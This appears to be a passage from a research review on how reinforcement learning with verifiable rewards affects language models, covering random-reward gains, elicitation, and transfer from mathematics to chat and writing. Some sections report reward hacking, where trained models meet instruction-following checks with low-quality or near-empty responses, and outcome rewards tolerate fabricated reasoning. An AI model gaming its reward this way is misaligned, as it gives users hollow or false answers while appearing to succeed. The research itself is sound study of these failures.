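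The runs were also small. Each took 20 to 27 GPU-hours, training responses were single replies of at most 3,072 tokens, and the models did not use extended thinking. Apart from the one repeated run, each combination in the table was trained only once. No run used random rewards, which is a serious omission because the mathematics gains are so similar under every reward.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

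One explanation for this similarity is elicitation, the idea that short training mostly brings out abilities the starting model already has. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known evidence for it in *Spurious Rewards*, including the 21.4-point gain from random rewards that Gupta and Joshi cite. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly poor rewards, starting from 49.4% on MATH500. Its score rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, 27.1 when they rewarded the model's own most common answers, 24.1 when they rewarded chosen wrong answers, and 13.8 when they rewarded any answer placed in a box.

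Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for solutions without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. Without any training, starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening made Llama models much less accurate, and random or wrong rewards seldom helped Llama or OLMo models.

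Under random rewards, every response's advantage averages out to zero, so it is not obvious how they can strengthen anything. Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability relative to its previous value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 60% can rise to 72%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Habits that are already common would therefore gain the most.

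Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disputed this explanation. They derived bounds on the clipping effect and concluded that it is too weak to provide a meaningful learning signal. Clipping makes the policy's responses more predictable, but not necessarily more accurate. They also found that random rewards improved Llama models, so the gains are not limited to Qwen.

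Memorized test problems are another possible cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on uncontaminated problems, correct rewards produced steady gains but random and wrong ones did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that wrong rewards also improved Qwen3-8B, but not a Llama or an OLMo model, and attributes the gain to memorized answers. Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of memorization than Qwen2.5-Math, but the result matters here because the near-tie in mathematics also comes from Qwen3 models.

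Memorization cannot explain everything, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems with OLMo-2, one of the models that had seemed immune. The effect depended on how far the model's original training had progressed. At the end of the main pre-training stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Soon after the model began training on more carefully selected text, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, though most of that gain came from four of the eight runs. Across the twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 at only three.

 

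A single run with random rewards can therefore mislead in either direction. The result for wrong answers also needs qualifying, because Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were right. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on labels verified as wrong entrenched the model's existing errors and reduced its accuracy.

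Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared training with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems and on 10,000 varied prompts. They report that training on the mathematics problems can improve performance in mathematics if the model already tends to answer correctly, while training on the varied prompts made outputs more random and degraded the model's abilities. The two sets differed in size as well as breadth, so breadth may not be the only cause of the different results.

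### What short training brings out

Several results from Yin and colleagues suggest that training elicited abilities the model already had. After one pass through the Math prompts, the RLVR policy solved only 7.3% of HumanEval, far below its starting score, but after five passes it solved 81.1%. Competition mathematics is very unlikely to have taught it to program between those passes. It was more likely learning how to present its answers, which is also how Yin and colleagues interpret the early scores. In another run, 1,000 Chat prompts and 15 rounds of training were enough for the whole gain on HumanEval and almost two thirds of the gain on MATH500.

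They argue that the mathematics gains reflect better reasoning, because badly formatted answers made up only 1.8% of the base model's responses on MATH500. But they counted endless repetition and restating the problem as reasoning errors, so some of the improvement may come from finishing solutions properly. With 32 attempts per problem, the base model solved 33.3% of AIME problems, the Chat policy 36.7% and the RLVR policy 38.9%. Relative to the scores, these gaps are much smaller than those for single attempts.

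Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied the same starting model more directly. RLVR raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the starting model begin every response with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised accuracy to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. They then generated responses with the starting model but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

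A small number of changes can still amount to a new ability. When the untrained model used its own preferred token at those points, accuracy reached only 14.7%. It could write most of a good solution but did not reliably choose the tokens that led to one.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that brief training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model mainly taught it to mark its final answer in the required way. They also examined 29 grade-school problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterward. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once.

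### The control that a rubric experiment needs

Elicitation makes a high recovered share hard to interpret. On MATH500, the Chat policy gained 7.6 points and the RLVR policy gained 8.2, so the recovered share is 0.93 if the reward model is treated as a rubric. If random rewards would have produced a gain of 6 points, the reward model added 1.6 points and the answer check added 2.2. A difference of 2 points between repeated runs could reverse which of the two added more.

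The random-reward control has to use the same prompts as the run it is compared with, because random rewards can help on narrow mathematics problems and do harm on broad requests. It also needs several runs, because the effect varies widely between them. A well-chosen prompt is another useful baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting, which requires no training.

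The open-ended results depend less on this control. Training on the same Web prompts led to very different AlpacaEval scores with the answer check than with the reward model, so what the reward measured must have affected the scores.

### Why longer training may differ

Shao and colleagues limited their claim about elicitation to the amounts of compute common in open-source projects. Each run by Yin and colleagues used about 61,000 responses, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million. Over a longer run, the policy can build on solutions it could not have produced at the start.

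There is some evidence of this. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps after progress had apparently stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when they scored answers without regard to format. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, correct rewards first increased the use of Python and later reduced it as the model's reasoning in plain language improved. RLVR's lead may also grow with longer training. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, it led the Chat policy by 1.3 points after five passes through the prompts and by 3.5 after fifteen, although differences this small could be noise.

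A reward with partial credit might do more than either. Clay and colleagues found that a right-or-wrong reward could not teach a model to produce a sentence it never wrote by itself, but they report that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach such behavior. Rubrics could in principle provide such a reward. However, in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested methods with dense rewards on a graph-search task that the model never solved, and found that none of these methods worked but that adding easier examples did.

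Longer training also gives a policy more time to exploit its reward, and 60 rounds may be too few to reveal slow-starting reward hacking like that seen with planted biases.

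## What training on mathematics does for writing, chat and instruction following

If reasoning learned from answer checks carried over to essays and conversation, developers would have less need for rubrics. Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training with an answer check improved chat less than training with a reward model did. That comparison does not show how much mathematics training helps with these tasks, or whether it damages other skills.

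### The Transferability Index

Much of the later work responds to *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, July 2025), which tested more than 20 open-weight models that were strong in mathematics. It divided the tests into mathematics, other reasoning (such as code, science and planning) and "non-reasoning" tasks. The non-reasoning tests were CoQA (a series of questions about a passage), IFEval, HaluEval (spotting fabricated information) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

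Their Transferability Index divides the gain outside mathematics by the gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the average relative gain over the tests in a group. Suppose a model's mathematics score rises from 20% to 40% (a relative gain of 100%) and its instruction-following score rises from 60% to 66% (a relative gain of 10%). Its index is then +10. A model that improves in mathematics and gets worse elsewhere has a negative index.

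All nine models in the audit that were fine-tuned on worked solutions had negative indices for non-reasoning tasks, from −3.1 to −166.3. Of the six trained with reinforcement learning, five had positive indices, from +11.4 to +104.5, and DAPO-Qwen-32B had an index of −6.8. These models also differed in size, data and starting point, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once using GRPO with an answer check and twice by fine-tuning on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B, with one set written using extended thinking and the other without it.

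| Test | Before training | Fine-tuned, thinking | Fine-tuned, no thinking | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Index, non-reasoning | – | −41.2 | −250.2 | +29.3 |

Reinforcement learning clearly did less damage than fine-tuning, but the evidence that it improved general ability is much weaker. CoQA accounts for 88% of the total relative gain on the four tests because its starting score was low, and without it the index falls from +29.3 to about +5. IFEval rose by less than a point. The index also exaggerates losses when the gain in mathematics is small, so the model fine-tuned without thinking has an index six times as bad as that of the model fine-tuned with thinking, even though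 it lost less on these tests.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how much each changed the model. When asked to write a resignation email, the model trained with the answer check produced 14 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, while the fine-tuned model produced 158, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". Patterns from its mathematical training had evidently carried over to email, where they were of little use. But fine-tuning also used a learning rate 50 times as high, which may account for some of the difference.

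### The same mathematics problems with two models

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) trained two models on this set of problems with an answer check. One was again Qwen3-14B-Base, and the other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. The table averages the paper's published scores within each group and lists the general tests separately.

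| Tests | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after | Gemma 3 before | Gemma 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 28.8 | 40.9 | 34.6 | 36.7 |
| Coding (3) | 20.6 | 23.4 | 21.5 | 21.9 |
| Knowledge and planning (5) | 41.2 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
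| Refusing harmful requests (2) | 51.7 | 43.7 | 52.2 | 50.8 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, which the group averages don't show. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose by 4.9 points for Qwen3 and fell by 2.2 for Gemma 3, while accuracy in using tools fell by 8.2 points for Qwen3 and rose by 9.3 for Gemma 3. Both models got worse at following instructions, judging facts and refusing harmful requests, though Gemma 3's losses were small enough to be noise.

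The Qwen3 experiment closely replicates the earlier one, with the same starting model and nearly the same recipe, but the results disagree. Scores on IFEval and HaluEval rose slightly in 2025 and fell by almost 7 points each in 2026. Each team reports a single run, so the difference could come from chance, the longer training (200 steps instead of 140) or the way they ran the tests. Testing methods certainly affect scores. Huan and colleagues measured a rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on ACPBench, a planning test, which accounted for most of their index for other reasoning. Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the untrained model on the same test, so training added only 12 points.

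On Huan and colleagues' four non-reasoning tests, the new scores give an index of about +125 for Qwen3 and +100 for Gemma 3, although two of the four scores fell for Qwen3 and three fell for Gemma 3. The index alone would not have revealed these losses, because the large gain on CoQA outweighs them.

The earlier conclusion still holds as a comparison with fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, Gemma 3 got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen3 got worse on ten. But the claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics generally improves other skills does not hold, because the result depends on the model and the test.

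Some of these scores may reflect the format of the answers more than the models' ability. HaluEval requires a yes or no answer, yet both fine-tuned models scored 0.0%. They are unlikely to have misjudged every item, so they probably failed to give answers that the scoring program could read. The original Qwen3's low scores on HaluEval and CoQA may have a similar cause. The trained Qwen3 also made real errors. In one item, the models had to judge whether it was a hallucination to say that the magazine *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*, given that the latter ran from 1844 to 1846. The original model correctly answered yes, and the trained one answered no. In a tool-use task about axolotls, the original model made the one call required. The trained model made the same call, then invented further interaction and repeated the call, which counted as a failure.

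Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simplified model in which a policy first picks a strategy $z$ and then carries it out. Training on prompts $x_i$ changes the choice of strategy on a new prompt $x'$ as follows:

$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi_t$ are the probabilities before and after training, and $c$ measures how similar the policy's internal features are for the two prompts. Suppose training on one mathematics problem multiplies the odds of using a long, step-by-step strategy rather than a short one by nine. On a new prompt with $c = 0.5$, those odds rise by a factor of $9^{0.5} = 3$, so a policy that used the short strategy 75% of the time now uses it 50% of the time. This shift may help with a science question but hurt in a task that needs exactly one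 tool call. The derivation assumes fixed features and unrelated training prompts, and Cheng and colleagues claim only that their results are compatible with it. It could explain why the same data can help one model and harm another, since the outcome depends on the strategies each model favored at the start.

### Writing and conversation

None of these tests measures the quality of an essay or the helpfulness of a reply. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that reason at length before answering with counterparts that do not, on two writing and two mathematics benchmarks.

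| Models | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct → Thinking | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 → R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

The gains in writing are all below one point. Writing scores span a narrower range than AIME scores, but the contrast is still large. On WritingBench, moving from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B adds 4.4 points, while switching on thinking adds 0.6.

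These pairs do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The Qwen3-8B row compares the same weights under two system prompts, so the training is identical and only the deliberation differs. The other rows compare separately released models, which may differ in many ways. For example, DeepSeek-R1's training also included supervised examples and general prompts. The table therefore measures what thinking adds to writing in models trained on a broad mixture of data.

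Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) concluded in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that reasoning learned through RLVR does not generalize well to open-ended tasks. Models trained to reason on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than models the team trained on chat prompts with a reward model. But most of the mathematics models they compared, such as OpenThinker2 and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, had learned by imitating worked solutions. Huan and colleagues found that this kind of training harms performance outside mathematics the most, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of RLVR.

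In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 mathematics problems with an answer check, and its average score on five chat and instruction-following benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 22.6. Training on 10,000 open-ended prompts instead, with a GPT-4o-mini judge and checklist-style rubrics, raised it to 28.3. Mathematics alone therefore produced about 70% of the gain from rubric training, even though the benchmarks test the kind of task used in rubric training.

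That share is less impressive than it sounds because the untrained model could barely hold a conversation, winning 0.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Mathematics training may have taught it mainly to answer the question and stop, as it probably did in the experiments by Yin and colleagues. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model averaged 29.3 without this training.

### Instruction following and factual accuracy

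A higher IFEval score may not mean better responses, because the checking programs test only a response's form. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows that frontier models can get full credit for responses that say almost nothing. When publicly released models were trained with these checks as the reward, they met more of the constraints, but the quality of their responses fell. Adding a bonus for responses that the original model would find likely, given the request without its constraints, helped to preserve quality. Models trained with this bonus scored higher than they had before training in 40 of 45 comparisons on rubric-based tests.

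Several studies report more factual errors after reinforcement learning on final answers. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that models trained this way tend to make more false or fabricated statements in their reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that evidence of increased hallucination is growing. This is plausible because an outcome reward does not penalize false statements in the reasoning when the final answer is still correct.

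*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports the same pattern in a medical experiment that involved no mathematics. Training on outcomes alone raised a model's rating for correctness by 0.60 points but lowered its rating for factual support by 0.43. The overall score rose from 3.42 to 3.65, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed the decline. The model retrieved medical evidence but made little use of it. Replacing the evidence with irrelevant text lowered its accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 17 for a model that was also rewarded for being faithful to its sources.

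The second model was almost as correct as the first (4.35 against 4.38) and had much better factual support. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* also reports that rewarding factual accuracy at each step reduced hallucinations while improving mathematics. The loss of factual accuracy therefore seems to occur because the reward doesn't cover it, rather than because reasoning conflicts with factual accuracy.

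### Deliberation, checking and knowledge

Training on mathematics might teach a model to think longer or check its work, or it might give the model knowledge of mathematics. The effect of thinking longer is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can train the same model with and without it.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the effect of thinking on chat. They trained pairs of models on 7,500 ordinary user requests with the same reward model, and only one model in each pair wrote out its thinking before responding. Thinking raised the average on three chat benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 31.8 to 39.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These models had first been trained to imitate thinking written by Gemini, but thinking also added more than 5 points in pairs that skipped this stage. The gains are much larger than those in the R2-Write table, perhaps because the reward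 model scored the chat responses, so training could favor thinking that improved them.

The same runs suggest that thinking did not cause the loss of instruction following. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFBench score fell from 28.2 to 17.0 after training without thinking and to 20.1 after training with it. In tool use, however, training with reasoning did more harm. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained one model to call tools directly and another to reason first, with everything else matched. Hallucinated tool calls rose moderately in the model that called tools directly and sharply in the one that reasoned first.

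Longer thinking also carries over to other subjects after little training. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 817 mathematics problems with long solutions. Its responses grew longer in other fields, and its scores rose by a relative 10.2% on GPQA and 11.8% on a logic test. So few mathematics problems can't have taught it much of the science that GPQA tests. Longer thinking carried over to both reasoning and non-reasoning tasks but was useful only for reasoning. In Huan and colleagues' audit, the same model's index was +16.8 for other reasoning tasks and −6.7 for non-reasoning tasks.

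Self-checking seems to transfer less readily from mathematics to writing. Liu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in the models' reasoning. Verifying results and backtracking from mistakes contributed a lot to correct answers on MATH500, but both were largely absent on WritingBench, where the same models mostly planned.

Training a model directly to check its own drafts improved its writing. Liu and colleagues built 3,000 examples in which a writer model revised its draft after criticism from a judge and presented the criticism as its own reflection. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on these examples raised its WritingBench score from 71.8 to 80.7, compared with 78.8 for imitating an ordinary thinking model and 76.7 for training on the revised answers alone. The 1.9-point lead over ordinary thinking is the closest estimate of what checking adds, though some of it may come from the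 judge's criticism having improved the final texts. Checking did not help in mathematics, where AIME 2025 scores stayed within about a point of those from ordinary training.

No experiment isolates the effect of mathematics training on knowledge. The best indication comes from HEAD-QA, a set of medical examination questions. Cheng and colleagues scored it from the probabilities that the model gave to each option, so neither long thinking nor the format of a written answer could affect the result. Mathematics training changed the score by +0.9 points for Qwen3 and −0.5 for Gemma 3, which suggests that medical knowledge stayed about the same. However, scores on MC-TACO, calculated the same way, changed by +13.5 and −8.4 points, so this method does not guarantee stable scores.

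Knowledge also can't explain transfer in the reverse direction. Dash and colleagues trained only on instruction following with checklists, and accuracy rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points on MATH500 and by 3.7 to 4.3 points on AIME 2024, where the gain amounts to about one problem. The checklists may have contributed little to even these gains. When Jiang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts, its MATH score rose from 54.0 to 58.2 with rubric rewards and to 59.7 with random rewards.

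### What the judges can see

WritingBench, HelloBench and the chat benchmarks all rely on model judges, which limits what these comparisons can establish. When Liu and colleagues had three models score the same 100 responses for general quality, the averages ranged from 7.05 to 7.35 out of 10. That is a range of 3 points on a 100-point scale, several times the gain from thinking on WritingBench. A strict judge would lower the scores of both models being compared, so the difference between them is steadier than either score, but a gain of half a point is still too small to interpret. Human experts agreed with 90.3% of the judges' evaluations, but they were reviewing the judges' scores and reasons, which makes agreement more likely than if they had scored the responses themselves.

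Chat judges also favor models trained on human preferences, so mathematics-trained models may score lower in chat partly because of how they present their answers. Judges could instead overrate these models' factual accuracy, because a judge without sources may miss a confident false statement. A model's chat scores could then rise while it becomes less accurate. Testing this would require taking a model that can already converse, training it only on mathematics, with and without written thinking, and then collecting blind human ratings of its writing and checking its facts separately.
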